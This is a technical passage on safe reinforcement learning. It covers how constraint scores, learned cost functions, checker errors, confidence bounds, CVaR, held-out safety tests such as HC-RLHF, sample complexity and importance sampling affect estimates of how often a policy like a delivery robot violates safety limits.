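A budget on total cost allows violations in every rollout, as in batch A earlier. A ban on violations doesn't, but it reduces a 1,000-step delivery to a single score of 0 or 1. Chen and Paternain point out that learning from such scores is very noisy when episodes are long. They propose sliding a window of $N+1$ steps along the rollout and counting the windows with no violation:

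$$\sum_{t=N}^{T}\ \prod_{u=t-N}^{t} \mathbb{1}(s_u \text{ is safe}).$$

When $N=0$, this is the number of safe steps, and when $N=T$, the only window is the whole rollout. The table shows an intermediate case, with invented rollouts of ten steps and a window of three.

| Steps with violations | Safe steps (out of 10) | Safe windows (out of 8) | Whole rollout safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 5 | No |
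| 5 and 6 | 8 | 4 | No |
| 3 and 8 | 8 | 2 | No |

The windowed score penalizes scattered violations more heavily than consecutive ones. That seems reasonable for the robot, since two separate near misses are probably worse than one that lasts two steps.

Chen and Paternain prove that a strict enough threshold on the average score guarantees whole-rollout safety for any window length. If at most 10% of rollouts may contain a violation, the average in the example has to be at least 7.9 safe windows out of 8. In experiments with two simulated robots on three tasks, they report a better balance of reward and safety than with either extreme, though the method adds a setting to tune.

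### What discounting does to the total

With a discount of 0.99, a violation at step 900 has a weight of $0.99^{900}$, or about 0.0001 of a violation at the start. This can reverse the verdict on a rollout. Suppose the robot keeps its distance for the first 138 steps of a delivery and then stays too close to somebody for the remaining 862. Its discounted cost is

$$\sum_{t=138}^{999} 0.99^t \approx 24.98,$$

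which is just within a budget of 25, while the undiscounted cost is 862.

The two totals are on different scales, which is part of the problem. If every step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, however long the episode is. A policy with 25 close steps spread evenly over 1,000 has a discounted total of about 2.5, so a trainer who discounts could lower the budget to 2.5. But the robot could still meet that budget while being too close for more than 600 steps at the end of the episode.

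Discounting does less harm in a cost critic, because the critic discounts from the current state rather than from the start of the episode. A violation at step 900 has a weight of 0.99 for the action one step earlier and 0.37 for an action 100 steps earlier. The policy can still learn from late violations, but the violation has almost no weight for a decision 500 steps earlier, such as turning into a crowded street. It is safer to use the discount in the critic and compare the undiscounted total cost with the budget.

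### Asking an evaluator about segments

Some constraints depend too much on context to program. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. The swerve may be acceptable at low speed but not at high speed on a clear road. A person watching a recording can often tell whether the swerve was acceptable, even if they can't write down a rule for it.

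Chirra and colleagues' method, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), learns the cost function from an evaluator's safety labels, though the trainer still has to know the budget. After each batch of rollouts, the evaluator, a person or a program, watches some of them in full and labels them segment by segment. A segment is labelled unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The trainer copies each segment's label to all its steps and trains a classifier on the individual steps.

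Copying labels is crude, but the more direct method, which multiplies the safety probabilities of all the steps in a segment, was unstable in training because the product collapses towards zero in long segments. If the labels are correct, an unsafe step always gets an unsafe label, while a safe step gets a mixture. The best estimate of the probability that a step is safe is then

$$p = \frac{G}{G+B},$$

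where $G$ and $B$ measure how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this probability is below one half. Suppose waiting at a kerb occurs in 100 safe segments and 300 unsafe ones, because near misses tend to happen just afterwards. The probability is 0.25, so waiting at a kerb gets a cost of 1 even though it is harmless. These errors only ever overstate the cost. A policy that meets the budget on the learned cost therefore meets it on the true one, provided that the labels are correct and cover every state.

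To limit the number of questions, RLSF asks the evaluator only about rollouts that contain enough new states. It groups similar states and treats a state as new if the evaluator has never labelled one from its group. RLSF therefore asks fewer questions as the policy's behaviour becomes familiar. In a comparison using a similar number of questions, this worked better than selecting rollouts at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

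Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks, using a script with access to the true cost in place of a human evaluator. In seven tasks it came within roughly 80% of the performance of the best PPO-Lagrangian run given the true cost. They also trained a four-legged robot without new labels, using a cost function learned from a much simpler robot. Its average cost in an obstacle task was 37.3, under a limit of 40.

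The number of labels varied widely between tasks. In the tasks that limited a robot's position or speed, the script gave one label per episode, and a car-like robot learned to circle within boundaries from about 1,060 labels. In the obstacle and driving tasks, the script labelled every step. One obstacle task used 7,892 rollouts of 1,000 steps, or nearly eight million labels, far more than any person could provide.

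### Learning from one verdict per rollout

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, only needs an evaluator to say whether a rollout is acceptable, without the cost function or the budget. It assumes that a rollout that has become unacceptable stays unacceptable. This is true of a crash and of going over a budget of 25 close steps.

A neural network reads the rollout in order and estimates, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that no violation has happened yet. Each step's factor is $q_t = p_t/p_{t-1}$, with the probability before the first step set to 1. The factors multiply to give the estimate for the whole rollout:

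$$p_T = \prod_{t=0}^{T} q_t.$$

The network outputs the factors directly and keeps them between 0 and 1, so the estimate can never rise. Suppose the estimate goes from 0.98 to 0.97, then to 0.30 and 0.29. The factors for the last three steps are 0.99, 0.31 and 0.97, so the step with the factor of 0.31 accounts for nearly all of the decrease. The network learns where to put the drops by comparing many rollouts. Steps that occur mostly in rejected rollouts get low factors, while steps that are also common in accepted ones get factors near 1.

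The cost of a step is $-\log q_t$, which is about 0.01, 1.17 and 0.03 for the three steps above. An ordinary constrained algorithm can add up these costs and compare the total with a budget. If at least 90% of rollouts should be acceptable, the budget is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. This budget is stricter than necessary. For example, if the network's estimate is 1 for 95% of rollouts and 0.01 for the rest, the average probability is about 0.95, which meets the 90% requirement, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the budget. The extra strictness does not protect against errors in the network's estimates.

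Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25 on total cost. TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all 12. A simpler method, which tried to learn the cost and the limit directly, exceeded 25 on seven. The table gives average reward and cost for four of the tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian (cost and limit known) | RLSF (limit known) | TraCeS (neither known) |
|---|---|---|---|
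| Four-legged runner | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |
| Half-cheetah runner | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Car circling within boundaries | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |

In these experiments, the script labelled the rollout so far every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks. In a separate test with a single label at the end of each of 5,000 rollouts, TraCeS met the limit on two of four tasks, narrowly missed it on a third and averaged 50.8 on the fourth, the half-cheetah. The method is supposed to make 90% of rollouts acceptable, and an average below 25 doesn't show that it did.

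Low and colleagues also ran a small study in which a person labelled 100 rollouts per training run according to whether the half-cheetah fell over. It stayed up in 67% of test rollouts with TraCeS, well short of 90%, and in 50% with RLSF. This is weak evidence that TraCeS is better, because there were only three runs per method and the results varied a lot between runs.

### When the checker is wrong

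Any checker, whether a person, a classifier or a program, will make some mistakes. Let $v$ be the true share of violating rollouts, $s$ the share of violations that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of safe rollouts that it wrongly flags. The reported share is

$$r = s\,v + f\,(1-v).$$

If 2% of rollouts violate the constraint, and the checker catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it reports

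$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.03 \times 0.98 = 0.0474,$$

or 4.7%. This is more than double the true rate, and 62% of the flagged rollouts are safe.

A trainer who knows the checker's error rates can calculate the true violation rate as $v = (r-f)/(s-f)$, where $r$ is the fraction of all rollouts flagged, $s$ is the fraction of violating rollouts flagged, and $f$ is the fraction of safe rollouts wrongly flagged. But when violations are rare, the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the trainer assumes that $f$ is 4% instead of 3%, the corrected rate falls from 2% to 0.9%.

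False flags make training too cautious. With a limit of 4%, the policy in the example is already safe enough, but its measured violation rate is 4.7%, so training keeps giving up reward to reduce that rate. The checker flags 3% of rollouts even when none violates the constraint, so a limit of 2% would be impossible to meet and an adjustable multiplier would keep rising.

Missed violations are more dangerous, because training can make them a larger share of the remaining violations. Suppose half of the robot's violations happen in front of people, where the checker catches all of them, and half happen behind people, where it catches 80%. The overall catch rate starts at 90% but falls towards 80% as the policy learns to avoid the violations penalized most reliably. The checker's error rates therefore need remeasuring as the policy changes.

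Chirra and colleagues found a different asymmetry when the evaluator is accurate and the learned cost function is wrong. The policy avoids states whose cost the function overestimates, so it never collects the labels that would correct the error. It keeps visiting states whose cost is underestimated, which lets the evaluator correct those errors. They suggest this asymmetry is one reason policies became too cautious when the trainer discarded old labels. Underestimates are corrected only if the rollouts that visit those states are sent to the evaluator, and a rule that selects only new states may leave them out.

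Low and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping some at random. With 1,000 labelled rollouts, the average cost incurred by a one-legged hopping robot rose from 18.0 with correct labels to 33.9 with 5% of them wrong and 49.0 with 20% wrong. They describe TraCeS as robust to error rates of up to 10%, which is fair for the other three tasks they tested, where the average cost stayed below 25, but not for the hopping robot. Random errors are also relatively easy to average out, whereas a real checker is likely to repeat the same mistake in similar situations.

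### Final cost and violations during training

Even with a perfect checker, the result depends on which rollouts the trainer counts. Suppose algorithms A and B each train the robot for 1,000 deliveries, with a budget of 25 close steps (steps on which the robot is too close to a person) per delivery. A averages 200 close steps per delivery for the first 500 deliveries and 10 for the rest, while B averages 30 throughout. A's final policy meets the budget and B's does not, but A's robot takes 105,000 close steps during training, compared with 30,000 for B's.

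The average over training that Ray and colleagues recommend would show this difference (105 per delivery against 30). It can still mislead when training runs differ in length. An algorithm that halves the average but needs ten times as many deliveries causes five times as many violations. For a robot that learns among real people, the total number of violations matters most. Ray and colleagues expected such training to become more common because human behaviour is hard to simulate. OpenAI's announcement of their benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the goal of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

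Many results cover only the final policy. Gronauer (2022) explicitly leaves safety during training out of scope in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. Low and colleagues trained for 10 million steps on the tasks in the table above, then calculated the costs from 100 test rollouts. They acknowledge that early exploration can be unsafe. He and colleagues' zero-violation result also applies only after training converges. Finding their cost function took 100 training runs in the first generation alone, because they trained two algorithms with each of 50 candidates.

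A low violation count from a shielded robot is no evidence of how its policy behaves without the shield, so the trainer has to test the final policy in the form people will use.

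## How many rollouts a safety estimate needs

The robot's 20 deliveries averaged 31 close steps, 6 over the budget of 25. Another 20 deliveries with the same policy would give a different average, perhaps one below 25. The more these averages vary from batch to batch, the weaker the evidence that the policy's true average is over budget.

### The standard error of an average cost

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the total cost of one delivery. If deliveries are independent, their variances add, so the total over $n$ deliveries has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing that total by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The square root is the *standard error* of the average:

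$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 20 close steps. With 20 deliveries, the standard error is about 4.5, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 40. The budget of 25 lies inside it, so we can't tell from this batch whether the policy is over budget. If the average stayed at 31, it would take 45 deliveries to make the excess twice the standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of deliveries, reducing it to 1 takes 400 deliveries, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 40,000.

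The $n in the formula has to be the number of deliveries, not the number of recorded steps. A robot that is stuck in a crowd at one step is probably still there at the next, so close steps come in runs and each one adds little new information. Treating the 20,000 steps as independent would give a standard error of only 1.2, which is too small.

The same formula covers violation rates. If a delivery scores 1 when it contains a violation and 0 when it doesn't, and the true violation rate is $p$, the scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For small $p$, the standard error as a fraction of $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so the relative precision depends on $np$, the expected number of deliveries with a violation. A standard error of one tenth of the rate requires about 100 such deliveries, which means about 10,000 deliveries in total if 1% violate the constraint.

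### What a clean batch rules out

If 1% of deliveries include a violation, the chance that a batch of 20 has none is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

So about four in five batches of 20 rollouts show no violations. The standard error of these batches is zero because all 20 values are zero, so it doesn't capture the uncertainty in the estimate.

A better approach is to ask which violation rates would make a clean batch surprising. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean deliveries in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

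$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean deliveries | Rates above this are ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Confirming even a lenient limit of 10% violating deliveries takes 29 deliveries without a violation, so a batch of 20 is too small. The bound rises quickly when there are violations. With one violation it is about $4.7/n$, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes roughly 4,700 deliveries instead of 3,000.

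These deliveries all have to come from the same policy. A trainer who updates the policy after every 20 deliveries and sees 3,000 clean ones in a row has tested 150 different policies. The record is good evidence about their average violation rate, but only the last 20 deliveries came from the latest policy, and they rule out only violation rates above 14%. In a simulator, the trainer can stop updating and run the final policy 3,000 times. A single physical robot making 20 deliveries a day would need 150 days. Showing that the violation rate is below one in a million would take three million clean deliveries.

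### Averages that hide a disaster

Suppose 19 deliveries have no close steps and one has 400. The average is 20, which is within the budget of 25 despite the one disaster, as with batch B earlier. This average is also a poor estimate of the policy's true average cost. The standard deviation of the 20 costs is about 89, so the standard error is 20, as large as the average.

This makes it easy to pass a policy that is over budget. If 10% of deliveries cost 400 and the rest cost nothing, the true average is 40. A batch of 20 has a 12% chance of containing no 400-cost deliveries, which gives a measured average of 0, and a 27% chance of containing exactly one, which gives 20. The policy therefore appears to be within budget in 39% of batches. When a batch contains none, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the trainer gets no warning that the average is unreliable.

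### Estimating the worst 5%

A designer worried about disasters might limit CVaR, the average cost of the worst rollouts. This limits the right quantity but makes sampling error worse. With 100 deliveries, the estimated CVaR for the worst 5% is an average of only five numbers. If those five deliveries cost 90, 110, 130, 170 and 400, the estimate is 180. If the last one had cost 150 instead of 400, the estimate would have been 130, so under a CVaR limit of 150, whether the policy passes depends on that one delivery.

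The five may also leave out the highest-cost deliveries. Suppose 1% of deliveries have a cost of 1,000, the maximum possible. They make up a fifth of the worst 5%, so they contribute 200 to the true CVaR, but 37% of batches of 100 deliveries contain none of them.

The same scarcity affects training. In the algorithm of Chow and colleagues, every rollout contributes to the part of the update that improves the main objective, but only rollouts with costs at or above the current estimate of the value at risk contribute to the part that enforces the CVaR constraint. In one of their experiments, a buyer has up to 20 time steps to accept a fluctuating price, and the constraint covers the worst 5% of outcomes. They set the number of sampled trajectories to 500,000, which puts about 25,000 in the tail, and evaluated each finished policy on another 10,000. The constrained policy had a CVaR of 2.00,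 compared with 4.46 for a policy that ignored risk, but its average cost rose from 1.18 to 2.00. The CVaR limit was 3, so the policy was more cautious than necessary, which Chow and colleagues attribute to the algorithm converging to a local optimum.

Much of the later work maximizes the CVaR of reward instead of constraining the CVaR of cost, but it has the same difficulty. According to *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learning from only a fraction $\alpha$ of the rollouts reduces sample efficiency by a factor of $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for the worst 5%. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add that the policy never learns from its best rollouts, and that the update can vanish if the worst rollouts all have the same total. This can happen with yes-or-no costs. If episodes end at the first violation and more than 5% of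 them violate the constraint, every rollout in the tail costs 1. The value at risk is also 1, so none of them exceeds it and the constraint has no effect on the policy.

Several remedies make use of the discarded rollouts. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every rollout but caps its total reward, so that a policy gains nothing by improving rollouts that are already good. The cap should be the value at risk of the best policy, which the trainer has to estimate. Luo and Delage add a second objective based on the quantiles in the tail, which an algorithm can learn step by step from every rollout, and report a substantial improvement over the standard method. These methods make learning more efficient, but a trainer still needs to see just as many bad deliveries to check that the finished policy meets a CVaR limit.

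### Why the training rollouts can't certify the policy

The calculations so far apply when the trainer chooses the policy before seeing the rollouts. Suppose instead that the trainer runs each of 20 candidate policies for 20 deliveries and keeps the one with the lowest measured cost. If every candidate has a true average of 28 and the standard error is 4.5, each has a 25% chance of a measured average below the budget of 25. The chance that at least one falls below it is over 99%, and the lowest of the 20 averages will typically be about 20. The trainer then deploys a policy that is 3 over budget because its measured average was about 5 under.

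This is the *multiple comparisons* problem, and it also occurs in ordinary training, even without an explicit list of candidates. Each update makes the actions that looked costly in the last batch less likely, including some that looked costly only by chance. Estimating the new policy's cost from that same batch therefore tends to give too low a figure. The solution is to test the chosen policy on data that wasn't used to choose it.

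Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general framework around this kind of guarantee. They call algorithms that provide it *Seldonian*. The user supplies a measure $g$ of unsafe behaviour, which is positive when a solution is unsafe, and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm, given data $D$, must satisfy

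$$P\big(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A Seldonian algorithm typically uses one part of its data to find a candidate and the rest to calculate an upper bound on $g$ for that candidate. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. An earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), traces the approach to reinforcement learning for digital marketing, where the only constraint was that performance should improve with high probability.

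In the delivery example, the usual upper bound is the average plus a margin based on Student's t distribution, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from the same data. Suppose the held-out deliveries average 21 with a standard deviation of 20. The policy passes with 100 deliveries, where the 95% bound is 24.3, but fails with 20, where the bound is 28.7. A trainer with little test data therefore has to aim well below the budget.

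### A held-out test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this scheme to language models. Here a rollout is one response to one prompt. A reward model scores its helpfulness and a cost model scores its harmfulness, both trained on human comparisons between responses. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

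1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train the language model on the first set to maximize reward, subject to a deliberately pessimistic constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit.
3. Generate responses to the prompts in the safety set and calculate the upper bound on their average cost. Return the model only if the bound is within the limit.

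The multiple in step 2 depends on the training batch size and the size of the safety set. It is much larger than the margin in the final test, to allow for multiple comparisons and make the candidate likely to pass.

In their first experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples, with $\delta$ set to 10%. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and were safe on a large separate dataset. By the formula for clean batches, zero failures in 30 rule out failure rates above 9.5%, so the result only just supports the promised 10%, and the overlap between the resampled sets weakens it further. The experiment also provides little evidence about the safety test, which had no unsafe candidates to reject, because the pessimistic training alone may have made them all safe.

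The second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 reserved for the safety test. It compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains average cost during training but has no final test. Both methods produced safe models at cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at the stricter limits of −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues ran each setting once and acknowledge that a single trial can't establish a failure rate.

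### What the guarantee covers

The probability $1-\delta$ applies to the whole procedure, not to the models it returns. Suppose $\delta$ is 10% and, over 100 runs, training produces 90 unsafe candidates and 10 safe ones. The test may pass 9 of the unsafe candidates and all 10 safe ones. The procedure meets its guarantee, since it returned an unsafe model in only 9% of runs, but nearly half of the models it returned are unsafe. A held-out test is therefore most useful when training already produces mostly safe candidates.

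Retrying also weakens the guarantee. If a trainer retrains after every failed test, an unsafe policy gets a new chance to pass each time. If an unsafe policy has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 64%, even with new test data every time. Reusing test data is worse, because the trainer then selects policies that happen to do well on that data. A trainer who plans up to 20 attempts can keep the overall risk at or below 5% by using new data and a $\delta$ of 0.25% for each attempt.

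The margin based on the t distribution assumes that the average cost is approximately normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues consider this reasonable for large samples, and with 4,000 responses it probably is, unless a few rare responses account for most of the harm. It is a bad assumption for the robot with rare disasters. Twenty clean deliveries would give an upper bound of exactly zero. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, requires only that costs have a known range. For costs between 0 and $C_{\max}$, it gives a margin of

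$$C_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The robot's cost per delivery ranges from 0 to 1,000, so with $\delta$ at 5% the margin is 274 for 20 deliveries, and reducing it to 5 takes about 60,000 deliveries. When high-cost violations are rare, bounding the share of deliveries with a violation takes far fewer deliveries, because the $3/n$ rule holds regardless of how large the violations' costs are.

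HC-RLHF's guarantee also depends on the cost model measuring harm accurately, and on users sending the same kinds of prompts as those in the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, in which case their prompts would no longer resemble the safety set.

### Samples needed to learn a good policy

Testing a finished policy takes the same number of rollouts whether the environment has ten states or ten million, as long as the cost varies equally from one rollout to the next. Learning a policy takes more samples when there are more states, because the algorithm has to find out what each action does in each state. Theorists measure how much data learning needs by *sample complexity*, the number of samples that guarantees a nearly optimal policy with high probability.

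Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples are needed for a CMDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a discount $\gamma$. Their algorithm can draw a random next state from a simulator for any state and action, and each draw counts as one sample. It uses these samples to estimate the transition probabilities, then solves the resulting model with an adjustable multiplier on the constraint. The policy's reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the budget allows. In the *relaxed* version, its expected cost may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, and in the *strict* version it may not exceed the budget at all. Even the strict version allows individual violations, such as the robot's 25 close steps, because it limits only the expected cost.

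A real robot can't jump to an arbitrary state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) extends the results to an algorithm that learns by running complete episodes of $H$ steps. It assumes that the trainer already knows one safe policy and its true cost. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues (simulator queries) | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
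| Liu, Li and Yang (episodes) | $\dfrac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

The relaxed counts match the known minimum for unconstrained problems, so a constraint adds essentially no samples if the policy may slightly exceed the budget. The strict counts are larger and also depend on $\zeta$, the *Slater constant*, which is the gap between the budget and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can use substantially fewer samples than their strict count in the worst case.

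The extra samples pay for a safety margin. The estimated cost is never exact, so an algorithm that must not exceed the budget has to aim for a slightly lower one, say $25-\Delta$. One way to lower a policy's expected cost by $\Delta$ is to use the safest policy instead on a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of deliveries. If rewards are at most 1 per step, this sacrifices up to $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward. Keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ requires

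$$\Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon\zeta}{H},$$

and the algorithm must estimate cost at least that accurately. In the relaxed version, an accuracy of about $\varepsilon$ is enough. Since the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, the strict version needs $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many, which is exactly the difference between the two columns for episodes. In the discounted case, $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $H$.

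For the robot, $H$ is 1,000. If the safest possible policy averages 5 close steps, $\zeta$ is 20. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, the relaxed version allows an expected cost of up to 26. The strict version requires estimating cost to within 0.02, which takes 2,500 times as many episodes. If the safest policy averages 23, $\zeta$ falls to 2 and the ratio rises to 250,000. A designer who can accept an average of 26 should therefore set the budget at 26 instead of insisting on 25 with no excess. If 25 is a hard limit, a trainer who aims for 24 and accepts an excess of up to 1 also avoids the extra samples, but gives up some reward.

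*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives an upper bound for the relaxed version that grows in proportion to the number of constraints. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) considers a budget on the long-run average cost per step, and the sample count for the strict version also grows as $1/\zeta^2$.

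None of these formulas is a practical guide to how long to train. With only 1,000 states, four actions and $\varepsilon = 10$, Liu, Li and Yang's relaxed formula gives 40 billion episodes before constants. The formulas describe worst cases in which an algorithm learns about every state separately. A neural network can apply what it learns about one slow walker to the next, so training in practice takes far fewer episodes. But the guarantees then don't apply to the resulting policies, which still have to pass a test on new rollouts.

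## Choosing start states, scenarios and replayed data to reach rare failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how often a simulated humanoid failed to stay on its feet. After just under 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes (the median of five training runs). By the $3/n$ rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall from random start states would take over 300,000 test episodes, more than were used for training. Finding a single fall took 77 hours on average.

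A trainer who controls where episodes begin can reach rare failures faster. If most of a robot's falls follow from a few awkward starting poses, starting more episodes from those poses produces more falls. The trainer then has to find those poses and account for their being far more common in the test than in normal use.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the start state. The network needed many examples of failure, but the fully trained humanoid almost never fell. They therefore used the last 200,000 episodes of training, when the policy was less capable and the humanoid fell more often. They trained the network on each episode's starting pose, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the actions, and whether the humanoid fell.

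The search draws 10,000 poses from the usual distribution, runs one episode from the pose with the highest risk according to the predictor, and repeats this until the humanoid falls. Scoring a pose takes far less computation than simulating an episode. The researchers also tested the method on a simulated racing car, where the start state is the shape of the track and a failure is hitting a wall. The table gives medians over five agents for each task.

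| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random starts | Episodes, guided by the predictor | Reduction in episodes | Reduction in time, including training the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 27 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 61 times |

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that splits into two factors:

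$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g(x)$ is the difficulty of start state $x$ and $h(\theta)$ is the clumsiness of policy $\theta$. If the early policy fails 100 times as often as the finished one, it provides 100 times as many examples for learning $g$. The network may estimate $h$ badly for the finished policy, but this doesn't matter for the search, because the ranking of start states depends only on $g$.

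The assumption doesn't hold if the finished policy has new ways to fail. For example, a delivery robot might move too slowly to trip on kerbs early in training, then learn to speed up and start tripping. The predictor would then rate kerbs as low risk and steer the search away from them.

A simpler method is to rerun the start states that led to failures in training, beginning with the most recent. Across five humanoids, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a fall. It found no falls for one of them, because the policy had learned to handle all of those starts but still fell from others.

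### Importance weights

A search can show that a policy fails, but not how often it will fail in normal use. Suppose 1% of the delivery robot's trips start outside a busy station, 10% of those include a violation, and no other trips do. The violation rate is then 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary deliveries contain one violation on average, and 37% of batches of 1,000 contain none.

The trainer now starts half of the test deliveries at the station. The observed violation rate rises to 5%, or about 50 violations in 1,000 deliveries, which is 50 times too high. To correct it, the trainer multiplies each result by an importance weight, as in the earlier correction for changed action probabilities:

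$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if delivery $i$ has a violation, $p(x)$ is the usual probability of start $x$, and $q(x)$, the *proposal distribution*, is its probability in the test. The weight for station starts is $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and $0.05 \times 0.02$ gives the true rate of 0.1%.

The weighted estimate is also much more precise. The variance of a single ordinary result is $0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.001. The variance of a weighted result is

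$$0.05 \times 0.02^2 - 0.001^2 = 0.000019,$$

which is about 50 times smaller. A thousand weighted deliveries are therefore as informative as roughly 50,000 ordinary ones.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the theoretically ideal proposal distribution, which samples only failures, in proportion to how often each would normally occur. Every sample would then have the same importance weight, equal to the true failure rate, so one sample would be enough to estimate that rate. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods only approximate the distribution.

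A trainer also rarely controls everything that leads to a failure. Uesato and colleagues show that if the trainer chooses only the start and chance decides the rest, the best proposal is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the start's normal probability and $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from it. If two starts are equally common but one is four times as likely to lead to failure, it should be sampled twice as often.

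They used their predictor in place of the true $f$ and counted how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. The humanoid needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for ordinary sampling, and the car needed 750 instead of 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are far smaller than those for finding one failure, because a search can find a failure from a single bad pose while an accurate estimate has to cover all the common ways of failing.

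### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose another 1% of deliveries start at a school gate, also with a 10% violation rate, and the predictor misses them. The true rate is now 0.2%. If the trainer starts every test delivery at the station, the estimate will settle at 0.1% no matter how many deliveries the robot makes. The standard error will be small, so the results will give no sign of the missed violations. As Corso and colleagues note, the weighted average is unbiased only if the proposal gives some probability to every possible failure.

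A tiny probability satisfies this condition but doesn't help much in practice. If one test delivery in 10,000 starts at the school gate, each of those deliveries has a weight of 100. About 99% of batches of 1,000 contain no violation from the gate, and their estimates are close to 0.1%, which is half the true rate. In most of the remaining batches, a single violation adds 10 percentage points, raising the estimate to about 10.1%. The average over all batches is still correct.

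Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered the failures well, since large gaps would have made the weighted estimates erratic. They could also compare the estimates with a reference failure rate from 20 million ordinary humanoid episodes. That comparison is stronger evidence, but running so many episodes would be impractical with a physical robot.

The usual protection is a *defensive mixture*, in which the trainer draws a fraction $\varepsilon$ of starts from the usual distribution and the rest from a riskier distribution $r(x)$. The weight is then

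$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\varepsilon\,p(x) + (1-\varepsilon)\,r(x)} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, no weight exceeds 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this bound to derive finite-sample guarantees. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) also uses a mixture, to test a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts (about one in 2,800) under ordinary testing.

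The mixture prevents extreme weights but doesn't find overlooked failures any faster. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, about five in 1,000 test deliveries start at the school gate, half as many as in ordinary testing. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary and guided tests side by side, and using the ordinary estimate if the ordinary tests find several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as running ordinary tests alone.

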